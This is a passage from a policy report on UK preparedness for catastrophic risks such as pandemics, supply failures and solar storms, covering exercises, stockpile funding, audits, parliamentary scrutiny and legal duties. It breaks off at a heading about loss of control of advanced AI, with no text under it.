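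Extra beds alone therefore cannot solve the problem. The plan also has to set out how to slow the disease, which other treatment hospitals will postpone, and where to find staff. Over the same 15 weeks, 840,000 deaths would average 8,000 a day, more than four times the usual number. If each sick person missed ten days of work, about 7 per cent of the workforce would be absent on average and perhaps 13 per cent at the peak, not counting parents at home with children. Electricity companies and food distributors would also need plans for these absences.

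The table sets some of these needs beside the British government's plans.

| Capability | Why a pandemic requires it | Government plans |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital surge | Far more patients than free beds | Update the NHS framework for pandemics |
| Protective equipment | Infected people may spread disease without symptoms | Refill stockpiles to revised targets; agree who gets scarce supplies |
| Testing | No test may exist for a new disease | Develop tests and expand them to the whole population if necessary |
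| Essential workers | Illness and childcare keep staff at home | Plan for absence in every department; revise the list of critical workers |
| Food and other supplies | Illness and border controls disrupt deliveries | Support supply chains and transport; help people who are isolating to get food |
| Communications | People need consistent instructions | Agree a plan across government for each phase |
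| Legal powers | Existing laws may not cover the measures needed | Draft an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" by March 2027 |

Each capability then needs someone to deliver it. An official chart published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) divides pandemic preparedness into numbered projects and names an organisation for many of them. NHS England handles excess deaths, for example, and the UK Health Security Agency handles horizon scanning. Another project is to stockpile laboratory supplies for the first four months of a pandemic. A set period like this makes a plan easier to check, because someone can work out how long the supplies would last.

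Preparations can be wasted if they assume the wrong threat. Masks and gowns stockpiled for an influenza pandemic, for example, may be little use against a disease that spreads through food or insects. DHSC therefore wants plans for all five main routes of transmission, and general capabilities that staff can adapt. Its response plan for health and social care so far covers only respiratory diseases, and officials were due to adapt it for the other four routes during 2026. The strategy is not an operational plan, and its section on protective equipment gives no quantities, so outsiders cannot compare the new stockpile targets with the worst case.

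### Why money for rare risks runs out

Most governments set budgets yearly, and a department that spends less than its allowance usually cannot keep the difference. This suits salaries and routine treatment but is a poor fit for stockpiles, which cost money every year, go out of date and produce no visible benefit until an emergency. If a stockpile saves lives, much of the financial benefit goes to employers, families and other departments, so it never appears as a saving in the accounts of the department that paid.

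In 2006 California bought mobile hospitals, ventilators and some 50 million respirator masks to prepare for a pandemic. Facing a deficit in 2011, the state stopped paying for their upkeep, which cost less than $6 million a year. It had lost most of that capability by the time Covid-19 arrived.

Earmarking money by law does not always protect it either. In 2010 the US Congress created a Prevention and Public Health Fund with a guaranteed income, then in 2012 cut $6.25 billion from its future funding to help pay doctors who treated older patients. In England, the health department moved about £4.3 billion from its investment budget to day-to-day spending over the five years to 2019. None of these decisions was irrational for the people who made them, because the immediate need was real and nobody could say when the next pandemic would come.

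The UK's main remedy is multi-year funding. DHSC says about £1 billion for health protection supports its pandemic strategy during the current spending review period. Pulse Today's *Government to invest £1bn as part of pandemic readiness strategy* describes this as money for the next five years, but notes that the review fixes day-to-day budgets only until 2028–29 and investment budgets until 2029–30. The strategy runs to 2030, so its last actions depend partly on the next review. The problem is greater for a new biosecurity centre in Harlow, which has £250 million for this parliament but will not be fully open until 2038. The House of Lords committee that reported in November 2026 also asked for multi-year funding, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lords Panel Urges Cross-Sector Tests for Emergency Plans* (2026).

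A ring-fence, which forbids a department to spend the money on anything else, protects a budget within that period. But it might mean that a hospital has to close a ward while money for a hypothetical emergency sits unused. A ring-fence also lasts only as long as ministers or legislators want it to. The money is somewhat safer if the government must announce any withdrawal publicly, and safer still if it comes from a separate levy instead of general taxes.

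Departments can also make preparedness cheaper to maintain. DHSC is rotating protective equipment through the NHS, which uses the oldest stock in its routine work and replaces it with new stock. If a stockpile held 500 million masks with a five-year shelf life, the NHS would need to use 100 million a year to avoid waste. Rotation works only for products that hospitals use regularly. For others, the government can pay a manufacturer to reserve production capacity, but it then depends on the factory, its staff and its imported materials being available during the emergency.

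Preparing spending decisions in advance would also help. Departments now have to estimate what their pandemic responses would cost, and the Treasury promised guidance in 2026 on relaxing spending controls in a crisis. Both measures could save days when ministers have to decide quickly, though neither funds equipment.

### Exercise Cygnus

An exercise can reveal that a plan depends on people who are not available or a warehouse that cannot deliver fast enough. The UK held several pandemic exercises between 2007 and 2017. The best known, Exercise Cygnus, took place over three days in October 2016 and involved more than 900 people. Its scenario was a severe influenza pandemic that had already lasted seven weeks, with no vaccine yet available.

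The exercise started in the seventh week of the simulated outbreak, which let the organisers test how hospitals, care homes and mortuaries would cope with huge numbers of patients and deaths. Nobody practised containing the disease, because it had spread long before then. The lack of attention to containment was also the main weakness of the plans being tested.

The report on Cygnus still found that British preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", as Driscoll recounts. It listed 22 detailed lessons, and officials had completed work on only eight by June 2020. Many of the staff had been reassigned to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

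One lesson did lead officials to draft a Pandemic Influenza Bill. The draft became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020, although it lacked some of the powers they turned out to need. However, the Covid-19 Inquiry later found that only a third of the masks in England's pre-2020 stockpile were usable.

Secrecy made it easier to leave the work unfinished. The government's 2018 strategy on biological security did not mention Cygnus, and the public learned of the exercise's findings from a leak after Covid-19 had begun. Until then, neither Parliament nor the care homes that would have to take patients from hospitals could ask why the work had stalled.

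### Exercise Pegasus

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the UK and devolved governments hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years. The exercise should test every stage of a pandemic, from the first outbreak to multiple waves over several years, and consider how to help vulnerable people. The inquiry also recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six months, unless national security prevented it.

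Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was the largest pandemic simulation in British history and the first national exercise of its kind in nearly a decade. According to DHSC's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), every government department took part, along with the devolved governments, local emergency planners and thousands of other people. The Scottish Government treated taking part as its main response to the inquiry's recommendation.

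The organisers invented a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. Participants dealt with the emergence of the disease on 18 September, its containment on 9 October and efforts to limit the harm on 30 October. The choice of disease made them think beyond influenza and Covid-19, and starting the exercise when the disease emerged corrected the main flaw in Cygnus. But three separate days, announced in advance, could not reproduce the exhaustion and staff losses of a pandemic lasting years. The organisers planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

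Some findings have appeared in DHSC's strategy. Participants needed a clearer understanding of who would make decisions, especially in local areas. Departments had not settled how to share scarce protective equipment among groups of frontline workers. They also knew too little about which public health measures would work against diseases that do not spread through the air, and what harm those measures might do. Earlier work to identify the legal powers a pandemic might require proved valuable.

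The government has started acting on these findings. In November 2026 it published the expectations for lead departments promised in the strategy, and it is drafting the new pandemic bill. Other commitments, such as rules for sharing scarce equipment and evidence on measures against each type of disease, can take until 2030. It is too early to say whether officials will complete more of their commitments than they did after Cygnus.

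Publication has been slow. Before the exercise, ministers promised to communicate its findings (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and a minister later told the Lords that the full report would come out in winter 2026, after the recovery phase (Westminster Brief). That would be more than a year after the live exercise ended on 5 November 2025. The inquiry wanted a report within three months. Officials could reasonably wait to include the recovery phase, but they could also have published a separate report on the first three phases.

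### What the Resilience Action Plan has delivered

The UK's wider programme is the Resilience Action Plan of July 2025. In it, the Cabinet Office reported steps on catastrophic risks, such as expanding its own role and strengthening risk boards. These steps all improve organisation rather than adding hospital beds, generators or food, although the work on knock-on effects should help officials see where they need more of these.

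The plan's example of a national power cut shows how organisation and equipment depend on each other. The Cabinet Office would send an emergency alert to mobile phones and tell people to listen to BBC Radio 2 or Radio 4. The alert would have to go out before the backup power at mobile phone masts failed, and later broadcasts would reach only people with a car radio or a battery-powered one.

The plan also committed the government to a national exercise every year and included large investments, with £4.2 billion over three years for flood defences in England and more than £1 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. Flood defences protect homes in most winters, so their budget does not prove that ministers neglect pandemics. But voters see flooding regularly, and it has a long-term investment programme that most rarer risks lack.

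In July 2026 the Cabinet Office published its first report on the plan's implementation. Besides Pegasus and the pandemic strategy, the main progress towards tested capability was a review of the government's 23 national response capabilities. Departments assessed these against the planning assumptions, and for the first time a dedicated team "red-teamed" the results, deliberately looking for weaknesses. Officials also examined whether local areas could cope with emergencies such as fuel shortages, loss of water supplies and excess deaths. The Cabinet Office said it was dealing with "systemic findings" from the national review, but did not say what they were.

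Other results were more concrete. A crisis management programme had trained more than 4,500 civil servants since 2023. Upgrades to an emergency telephone network covered 47 sites, with five more expected by March 2027. The government had also opened a Supply Chains Centre and begun updating its "War Books", which set out how departments would respond to an attack on the UK. It will test home defence in a national exercise in 2027. Apart from the recovery phase of Pegasus, the report listed no national exercise for 2026, despite the promise of one a year.

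Several items were late or unfinished. The Cabinet Office had promised a forum for government, business and voluntary groups in July 2025, but its first meeting was not due until autumn 2026. The minister's foreword listed a transport resilience strategy as already published, but according to the main text it was due later in 2026. Anyone judging progress from such a report has to check whether "delivered" means a working capability, a published document or a promise.

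The main achievements did not include building stocks of essential goods. The House of Lords committee found that the UK imports 80 per cent of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics, and that the country's last antibiotics factory closed in 2025. The committee called for more domestic production and for reserves of medicines, food and fertiliser.

### Finland's system

Reformers who want larger reserves often look to Finland, which the Lords committee visited. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency, founded in 1993, works to keep the economy and essential services running when imports stop, partly by stockpiling. In 2018 the government set targets of at least six months' grain and about five months' imported fuel. Medicine manufacturers and importers must also by law hold three to ten months' supply of many important drugs.

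The agency relies heavily on business. Companies that matter to food, energy, transport, health care and other sectors belong to industry groups called "pools", in which competitors plan together for shortages. Through the pools, officials can learn where firms' stocks and weak points are before a crisis. Most of this cooperation is voluntary, though the state can pay companies to keep equipment or stocks that they have no commercial reason to keep.

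A small levy on electricity and fuel pays for the system through a fund outside the ordinary state budget. The levy has typically raised around €40 million a year, or about €7 for each of Finland's 5.6 million people, and the fund has built up assets of about €2 billion. At the same amounts per person, the UK would pay about €500 million a year and need assets of about €25 billion. The yearly cost looks affordable, but the initial stockpile would be a large expense unless the UK built it up over decades, as Finland did. These figures exclude much of what companies spend.

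Finland also brings its future crisis leaders together in advance. Since 1961, its National Defence Course has taught politicians, executives, senior officials, journalists and others about national security. The course lasts about three and a half weeks, and roughly 200 people attend each year. They learn how the system works and, perhaps more usefully, whom to call. The House of Lords committee says the UK Resilience Academy should run a similar course. It would have to train about 2,500 people a year to reach the same share of the population, and they would be less likely to meet again because Britain is larger.

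Covid-19 partially tested the Finnish system. In March 2020 the agency opened its stores of protective equipment while other countries were struggling to buy any. The next month it spent millions of euros on masks from China that were unsuitable for hospitals, and its chief executive resigned. The stockpile gave Finland time, but the agency lacked the skill to buy in a chaotic market.

Many people doubt that the model would work elsewhere. Finland fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and kept conscription after the Cold War. Finns therefore have a clear reason to accept levies and duties that voters elsewhere might resent. Finland is also small, so it can rely more on personal trust to run the system.

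History is only part of the explanation, though. Britain kept reserves of flour, sugar and other foods until the 1990s, so a larger country can maintain stockpiles when its government thinks they are necessary. Britain might even find it easier in one respect. The Lords committee noted that nine retailers sell about 94.5 per cent of supermarket food, so agreements with them would cover most of that trade. The levy, the medicine stocks and the industry pools could work without conscription, but the public support that has protected them for decades would be much harder to copy.

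### Stress tests for companies

Private companies run most of Britain's food, energy and telephone networks, so the Lords committee wants the law to require essential businesses and public services to run regular stress tests. UK Parliament adds that the tests should cover several sectors at once. According to Westminster Brief, a peer proposed a broader law in July 2026 that would require departments, public bodies and large businesses to improve their preparedness and report on it.

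In a stress test, a regulator might ask every firm to assume a week without mains electricity. A supermarket chain would report how much food it could still deliver, how long its generators would last and which suppliers it needed. The regulator would then compare the answers to find conflicts that no company could find alone. For example, the supermarket chain, a hospital and a telephone company might all expect the same firm to deliver diesel on the second day. Each plan might look sound by itself, even though the firm could not supply all three.

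The difficulty is deciding what counts as a pass. Elisabeth Braw, a security researcher, told a UK parliamentary committee that nobody has defined how much normal activity must continue for a country to be resilient. It might be half or three-quarters. Bank stress tests avoid this problem because regulators can check whether a bank would still have enough capital after a recession. Other regulators would need an equivalent measure, such as the share of a supermarket's shops that could still sell basic foods.

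A review of British infrastructure, summarised in PreventionWeb's *Anticipate, react, recover*, offers a way to set such measures. The government would publish resilience standards every five years, and infrastructure operators would test themselves against these standards under a regulator's supervision and fix any weaknesses. Ministers would have to say openly how much disruption they would accept, since higher standards mean higher bills.

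An earlier Lords committee had instead asked for a duty on operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited business continuity plans, according to Parallel Parliament. Publication would help customers and investors, but it could also help attackers, and a plan can pass an audit without anyone having tried it. A stress test gives better evidence if the scenario is severe enough, so the regulator should choose the scenario, since companies would prefer an easy one. Small firms would need simpler tests, because a duty designed for a national grid operator could be unaffordable for a local food distributor.

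### When no outside help comes

Most emergency plans rely on the rest of the world functioning normally. After a flood, a country can borrow pumps, buy food abroad and bring in engineers. In a global catastrophe, its suppliers would face the same disaster and might refuse to sell, and a contingency fund would be of little use if they did. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Germany restricted exports of protective equipment and India restricted exports of paracetamol.

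A food reserve for a global catastrophe would need to be much larger than one for an ordinary emergency. British advice to households is to keep three days of supplies, which is reasonable for a power cut, but a volcanic or nuclear winter could reduce harvests for years. An adult needs about 2,100 kilocalories a day, which 0.62 kilograms of wheat would provide, so 70 million people eating little else would need about 16 million tonnes of grain a year. Britain harvests roughly 20 million tonnes of cereals in a typical year and feeds much of this to animals. In principle, it could survive a year without any imports if people ate that grain instead.

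Suppose instead that the harvest also halved, to 10 million tonnes. The country would be about 6 million tonnes short. At an illustrative £200 a tonne, that much grain would cost £1.2 billion, plus storage, and would cover only one bad year. The calculation ignores seed, waste and nutrition, so the real requirement would be greater. Even so, ministers would have a rough figure to use in deciding whether to buy all of the grain, some of it or none.

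To prepare for a severe cooling, a government could save more grain by planning how to slaughter livestock early, ration food and switch farmland to cold-tolerant crops than by filling warehouses. These plans cost little in advance, but the farming, transport and retail industries would have to rehearse them, because animals could eat the grain during a delay of a few months. Finland's six months of grain would give it time to make these changes but would not replace them, and its northern farms would be among the first to fail.

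A country that produces enough food may still be unable to feed its people if imports stop. New Zealand exports far more food than its people eat, but its only oil refinery closed in 2022 and it now imports all its refined fuel. Without diesel, farmers could not harvest much of the food or get it to the cities. Planners for a global catastrophe therefore have to identify the imports each essential service depends on, including spare parts, fertiliser and water-treatment chemicals. They can then store some of these, find substitutes for others and decide which services would have to stop.

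Countries could also agree in advance to keep trading during a crisis. In its pandemic strategy, DHSC accepts that British readiness depends on other countries, but warns that protectionism is growing and cooperation may become harder. A promise to share food or medicine would be hardest to keep when both sides were short. Agreements between neighbours that each supply something the other lacks seem more likely to hold than general pledges of solidarity. Governments could test these agreements in joint exercises where ministers have to decide whether to export scarce supplies.

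## Checking preparedness through audit, parliament and law

A government can write, fund and rehearse a plan without learning whether it would work, because the people who judge the results are often the people who wrote the plan. British officials distinguish assurance, which requires evidence from someone able to challenge those people, from reassurance, which is closer to asking the people in charge whether they are ready. The National Audit Office audits central government on behalf of Parliament. Its report *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) found that, before Covid-19, liaison officers from the local government ministry sought only reassurance from England's 38 local resilience forums, the groups of public bodies that plan for emergencies in each area.

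### Self-assessment

The cheapest check is for a department to rate itself. A template in the National Audit Office's *Overcoming challenges to managing risks in government* (2023) lists statements about good practice, such as that stress tests "are well planned and executed". Staff rate each statement from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Their answers are useful for starting a discussion, since a plan probably has a problem if its writers agree with a statement and the people who would carry it out do not.

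Outsiders learn much less from self-assessment. Two departments with equally good plans may rate themselves differently, and both have reasons to rate themselves too highly. Factual questions leave less room for exaggeration. A hospital asked when it last ran on its own generators for 24 hours can hardly inflate its answer.

In 2023 the UK moved away from self-assessment in cyber security by introducing GovAssure, under which independent assessors examine departments' most important IT systems. Of the 58 systems assessed in 2024, many were weak in basics such as tracking equipment, watching for intruders and planning for incidents, according to Government Transformation's *Government Cyber Resilience report* (2025). No similar scheme covers plans for pandemics or food shortages.

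### Checks by the centre of government

In February and March 2020, as Covid-19 was reaching the UK, officials from several departments reviewed the country's pandemic plans. They rated 82 per cent unable to meet the demands of a real incident. Only 9 of 76 plans mostly or fully considered what to do if suppliers or partner organisations failed. One lesson from Winter Willow, a large pandemic exercise in 2007, was that organisations should coordinate their continuity plans with those of their partners.

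The reviewers found these weaknesses within weeks, so the government could have found them years earlier, but nobody was responsible for looking. The National Audit Office reported that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that coordinated emergency planning, had no remit to formally check departments' plans. Its officials said they put pressure on departments that neglected a risk, but they had little time for this because 56 of the team's 94 full-time posts had gone to preparing for a no-deal exit from the European Union.

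In November 2021 the auditors recommended that the Cabinet Office publish standards of preparedness and arrange regular external checks against them. Five years later the Cabinet Office published its expectations of lead departments, which supply the standards, but the external checks are still missing.

### Red teams

A red team is a group assigned to find flaws in a plan. Its members do not have to propose a better plan or stay on good terms with the people who wrote the original, so they can question assumptions that colleagues have stopped noticing. A red team reviewing British pandemic plans in 2018 might have asked why planners assumed a new coronavirus would spread no further than SARS had.

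The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the UK and devolved governments regularly use red teams to challenge the evidence, policies and advice behind their preparations for whole-system emergencies. It wanted members from outside government and the civil service, because it blamed groupthink for some of the mistakes before Covid-19. The Cabinet Office used a red team in its recent capability review, which was better than having none, but if the members were civil servants, the team was less independent than the inquiry intended.

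Most experience with red teams comes from the armed forces and cyber security, where they can demonstrate a weakness by winning a war game or breaking into a network. They can't prove in the same way that a pandemic plan would fail, but they can test parts of it, which gives results that are harder to dismiss than an opinion. For example, a red team could ring every emergency number in the plan on a Sunday night, or order a warehouse to deliver 100,000 masks the next morning.

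Red teams have two common weaknesses. Managers can limit the team to minor questions, or accept its critical report and change nothing. A government can reduce both problems by letting the team choose what to examine and requiring the risk owner to answer each criticism in writing.

### A national audit of one risk

Auditors have a legal right to see departments' documents, and they report to Parliament instead of ministers. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) shows what they can find out about a single risk. Solar storms had been on the public risk register since 2011. The government put the chance of a severe storm at 5 to 25 per cent over five years, and in 2022 estimated that it could cause around £9 billion in economic damage.

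The auditors expected each department to check whether its general emergency plans would cope with a solar storm, fill any gaps and share the result with the department coordinating the risk. In 2023 and 2024 the energy department asked other departments for their plans and received few replies. Only the electricity and aviation plans were well developed. Departments blamed competing priorities, a lack of resources and, in some cases, having no way to engage with the relevant industry. Nobody at the centre had checked whether the plans were good enough. The government had held three discussion exercises in 2024 but no full simulation with local responders.

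No department had the overall lead on solar storms, so the energy department had coordinated the work without a formal appointment, and it found it hard to get senior officials to attend meetings regularly. The science department took over in April 2025, and the government made this official that December. The auditors still found some confusion about which department was responsible for what.

The auditors did not try to judge fully whether the UK was prepared. There was no standard to judge against, because the government had not said how much disruption it would accept. Its 2021 strategy made 12 commitments but set no target level of resilience and gave no costs. The auditors had met the same problem with pandemics, where they found no evidence that the government had agreed before Covid-19 how much risk it was willing to take. Auditors can report that a target is missing, but only ministers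 can set one, for example by deciding whether a week without satellite navigation is tolerable.

The National Audit Office recommended that the science department define the resilience it wants from each sector, test several scenarios besides the reasonable worst case, and hold an exercise with industry and local responders within three years. These recommendations are specific enough for Parliament to check whether the department has followed them.

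Auditing one risk at a time is slow, however. Even at two audits a year, auditors would need nearly 50 years to cover the 95 entries in the current register. Auditors also mainly examine risks the government has already recognised. If no department is responsible for a worldwide harvest failure, there is no plan to audit, though auditors could report that gap.

### The November 2026 audit of risk management

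The National Audit Office's *Risk management in government*, published on 18 November 2026, assesses how well public bodies across central government manage all kinds of risk, from fraud and failing projects to pandemics and climate change. The auditors examined these bodies' skills and systems, the attitudes of their leaders, the influence of their risk specialists, and whether risk management affects decisions.

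The auditors concluded that many bodies had improved their risk management in recent years, with help from a central team, the Risk Centre of Excellence. But most of the progress was in tools, frameworks and processes. Bodies still varied widely in whether they used risk management to make decisions, how they handled risks that cross organisational boundaries and how well they responded to new threats. The auditors called for leaders to encourage staff to discuss concerns openly, and for organisations to take risk into account when they set priorities and allocate money.

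Auditors have long reached similar conclusions. The National Audit Office's *Managing Risks to Improve Public Services* (2004) found that departments had put the "machinery" of risk management in place but needed to do more with it. The National Audit Office (2011) gave departments six principles for using risk management to improve decisions. Its pandemic report ten years later again found large differences between departments in the capacity and maturity of their risk management.

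The pandemic report is the more useful of the two recent audits for judging preparedness, because it shows that the government had no detailed plans for shielding vulnerable people, supporting jobs or managing disruption to schools. The 2026 audit helps explain why such gaps last. A department can keep an excellent risk register and still spend its money on other things, so outsiders should ask for an example of a decision that the register changed.

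### Parliamentary committees

Unlike auditors, committees of MPs and peers can question ministers in public. They can also tell ministers that they have accepted too much risk, whereas auditors may not question the merits of a policy. The 2021 House of Lords committee wanted Parliament to scrutinise the risk assessment itself, arguing that the process should not "shy away from politics".

Both Lords committees that have examined resilience since 2020 were temporary, so neither could call ministers back year after year, which permanent committees are better at. The Commons Defence Committee found that the Home Defence Programme, the government's planning for an attack on the UK, was unfinished a year after it was due. It described cross-government work on resilience as "nowhere near where it needs to be", according to the UK Defence Journal's *Report warns UK's shrinking mass is eroding NATO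 leadership*. Persistence does not guarantee results, though, as the committee also had to repeat an earlier call for a homeland security minister.

Committees work better with regular information than with only what ministers choose to tell them. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the UK and devolved governments each report to their own legislature at least every three years on preparedness for whole-system emergencies. Each report would list the risks the government had identified, the recommendations it had received for reducing them, and whether it had accepted or rejected each recommendation. It would also compare the economic and social costs of accepting each risk with the costs of acting to reduce it, and give a timetable for carrying out the accepted recommendations.

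The cost comparison is the most demanding item. For example, a government that decided not to build a food reserve would have to publish what it expected to save and what a shortage might cost. A yearly statement by the prime minister would attract more attention than a detailed written report, but the report would give committees more to check.

### Whether preparedness scores predict results

Scores allow outsiders to compare countries and follow progress, provided that they measure something useful. The Global Health Security Index, one of the best-known sets of scores, came out in October 2019, shortly before Covid-19 tested it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, using published information to answer 140 questions about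 matters such as laboratories, response plans and health systems.

The United States came first with 83.5, the UK second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th with 54. The United States and the UK then had some of the highest death rates among rich countries in the first year of the pandemic, while New Zealand had one of the lowest.

Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, so researchers compared larger groups. Abbey and colleagues (*PLOS One*, 2020) concluded that the index did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, did against Covid-19. Aitken and colleagues (*Journal of Infection*, 2020) found that countries with higher scores had a heavier recorded burden of the disease.

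High-scoring countries tend to have older populations, who were more likely to die, and better systems for recording deaths. These differences are a likelier explanation for the second result than preparation making things worse. Suppose two countries of 10 million people each have 12,000 excess deaths (deaths above the normal number). One has 2 million people over 65 and the other has 500,000. If Covid-19 is expected to kill 1 per cent of people over 65 and 0.05 per cent of everyone else, the older country should have 24,000 deaths and the younger one 9,750. The older country therefore did much better, with half its expected deaths, while the younger one had 1.23 times its expected number. But if the younger country recorded only a quarter of its deaths and the older one recorded them all, official figures would make the younger country look four times safer.

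Ledesma and colleagues made both corrections in a 2023 paper in *BMJ Global Health* covering some 180 countries. They took estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research institute, divided each country's figure by the number expected for its age structure, and allowed for national income. After these adjustments, higher index scores were associated with lower mortality (coefficient −0.21, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08). Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for this result.

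There are two reasons for caution. Several members of the team had helped produce the index. More importantly, the link did not appear when the team used excess death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported Covid-19 deaths. Many poor countries do not register most deaths, so the result depends on the model used to estimate unregistered deaths.

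A larger group, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, had also allowed for under-counting and age but reached a different conclusion. Their 2022 study in *The Lancet* covered 177 countries and territories up to September 2021 and looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died. Age structure explained about 47 per cent of the differences in the share who died. Neither the index nor an alternative set of scores based on visits by international experts had a meaningful link with either outcome.

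Trust was a better predictor of infections. The collaborators estimated that there might have been 40 per cent fewer infections if people everywhere had trusted each other at least as much as Danes do, and 13 per cent fewer if they had trusted their governments as much as Danes trust theirs. These figures hold only if trust caused the difference in infections, which a comparison between countries cannot establish.

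On this evidence, the index may have been modestly linked to survival, but it was a poor guide to which well-resourced countries would cope. It measured capabilities on paper, and could not measure whether leaders would use them quickly or whether the public would cooperate. It also covered only one type of disaster. Governments most need to know whether raising their country's score makes it safer, and none of the studies tested this.

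### Publishing performance against NATO's baselines

The House of Lords committee wants the UK to publish how well it meets NATO's seven baseline requirements, which cover continuity of government, energy, uncontrolled movements of people, food and water, mass casualties, communications and transport. Allies report on their own progress, mostly in secret.

Publication could help settle a disagreement about whether the UK is doing enough. In October 2025 a defence minister told Parliament that the UK was committed to Article 3 of the NATO treaty, which requires members to maintain their capacity to resist attack (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Commons Defence Committee thinks the UK may be failing to meet that obligation (Defence Online). The chair of the Lords committee told defence witnesses that the Commons committee had found that not much appeared to have been done on the baselines (UK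 Parliament).

Experience with the health index suggests that the government should avoid publishing a single overall score. A country could score well because it had plans for all seven requirements, even if none of the plans worked. It would be more useful to publish measured results for each requirement, such as how many hours the mobile phone network kept running in a test without mains power, or how many extra patients hospitals took in during an exercise. The public would also learn more from year-to-year changes in the same measure than from Britain's rank among allies, since countries differ so much in size and geography.

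Even good measures of preparedness would need regular checking against events. After each serious power cut or outbreak, auditors could compare the published figures with what happened and drop the measures that proved misleading. But most of these tests would come from ordinary emergencies, and a hospital system that copes well with a bad winter may still fail in a catastrophe many times larger.

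### Legal duties

A law can make preparation compulsory and require someone to report on it, as the American act of 2022 did for assessments. Its effect depends on how precise the duty is and who can enforce it. Britain, Wales and Finland have taken different approaches.

| Law or body | Duty | Enforcement | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Local responders must assess risks, plan and cooperate | Ministers or other responders can go to court | Meets its objective, but assurance is weak |
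| Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 | Public bodies must set long-term objectives and take reasonable steps to meet them | Commissioner and auditor review and recommend | Changed some practices, but not the whole system |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Reviews the government's report on the future once a parliamentary term | Political pressure only | Regular debate; little direct effect on laws |

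#### The Civil Contingencies Act

The Civil Contingencies Act gives its main duties to the emergency services, councils and health bodies. They must assess local risks, write emergency plans, make sure they can keep working in a crisis and warn the public. Utilities and transport companies have lighter duties to cooperate and share information. A minister can demand an explanation from any of these bodies. A minister or another responder can also take one to the High Court for failing in its duty, but responders are unlikely to sue each other because they depend on each other in every emergency.

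The Act requires councils to have emergency plans but places no equivalent general duty on central government departments. Departments that lead on national risks, including catastrophic ones, follow guidance instead.

The Cabinet Office reviewed the Act in 2022 and, according to Field's summary, found that the Act met its objective and that there was little appetite for a fundamental overhaul. But it saw a case for making responders explain publicly how they comply, turning voluntary standards into legal ones and going beyond voluntary assessment. The National Preparedness Commission, an independent group, published a much longer review at about the same time, with 117 recommendations. Field also wants an accreditation system in which assessors would check that organisations met the standards.

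Reform has been slow. In November 2026 the Lords committee was still asking the government to give local resilience forums a legal status, clear responsibilities and stable funding, according to UK Parliament. Martin (2026) reports in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the committee also found the government's legislation was "not keeping pace" with the problems it had identified. The committee wanted broader regulation of cyber security, and regulators with enough resources to enforce it.

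#### The Welsh Act

The Welsh law covers far more than emergencies. Public bodies, including the Welsh Government, must set objectives that contribute to seven national goals and consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A Future Generations Commissioner can review how a body works and make recommendations, which the body must follow unless it has a good reason not to. The Auditor General for Wales must examine every body covered by the Act at least once every five years.

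Courts have played almost no part. When campaigners used the Act to challenge a school closure, a High Court judge refused to let the case proceed and described the duty as deliberately vague and aspirational. In 2025 the Auditor General reported that the Act was making a difference but had not brought about the system-wide change its makers intended.

For catastrophic risks, the most useful parts of the Welsh model are the compulsory audit every five years and the duty to answer recommendations. The broad goals are less useful, because a public body can meet them through housing or transport policy without preparing for a pandemic.

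#### The Finnish committee

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are all MPs. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on long-term issues, and the committee prepares parliament's response. This gives MPs a regular reason to discuss subjects they would otherwise put off, and the committee continues when the government changes.

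The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future rarely handles bills and has no control over budgets, so ministers can hear its advice without acting on it. Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, political scientists who have studied the committee, credit it with encouraging MPs to think further ahead, but its direct influence on legislation appears small. Nobody has shown that it made Finland better prepared for a disaster. Finland maintains its stockpiles under separate laws and with separate funding.

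A British law could borrow from all of these by requiring a named minister to keep a tested plan for each catastrophic risk, with an audit every five years and a deadline for answering the auditor. A court could then decide whether a plan existed and whether anyone had tested it, but it could not sensibly judge the plan's quality. For that, Parliament would still need expert auditors and a committee that reads their reports.

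### Secrecy, box-ticking and unfinished recommendations

Officials can use secrecy to protect the country or to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. One remedy is to let a few trusted people see everything and publish their conclusions. They could report that half the plans are inadequate, for example, without revealing which power station has no spare transformer. Auditors already handle secret papers, and the Defence Committee has asked for classified briefings on the UK's NATO commitments. The public has to trust the conclusions, but that is better than relying only on the department's word.

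Box-ticking begins when a department prepares for the check instead of the emergency. If auditors count plans, departments will write them, and staff may spend weeks on documents that nobody would open in a crisis. Unannounced tests are harder to pass with paperwork alone, but they cost money and disrupt normal services. A government would therefore have to save them for the most important capabilities, such as emergency communications and hospital surge capacity.

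Governments also accept many recommendations but don't finish carrying them out, as happened in the UK with most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus. The National Audit Office now keeps a public tracker of every recommendation it has made since April 2019, which makes it harder for departments to drop one unnoticed.

A tracker's usefulness depends on how it defines "complete", because a department may count publishing a document as finishing the job. Whoever makes a recommendation should therefore state in advance what evidence would show that it is complete, such as a successful delivery from the stockpile within 48 hours, and should decide whether the department has produced that evidence. For the few recommendations that matter most, a committee could also question the responsible minister every year until the auditor agrees the work is done.

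## Applying the steps to the loss of control of advanced AI

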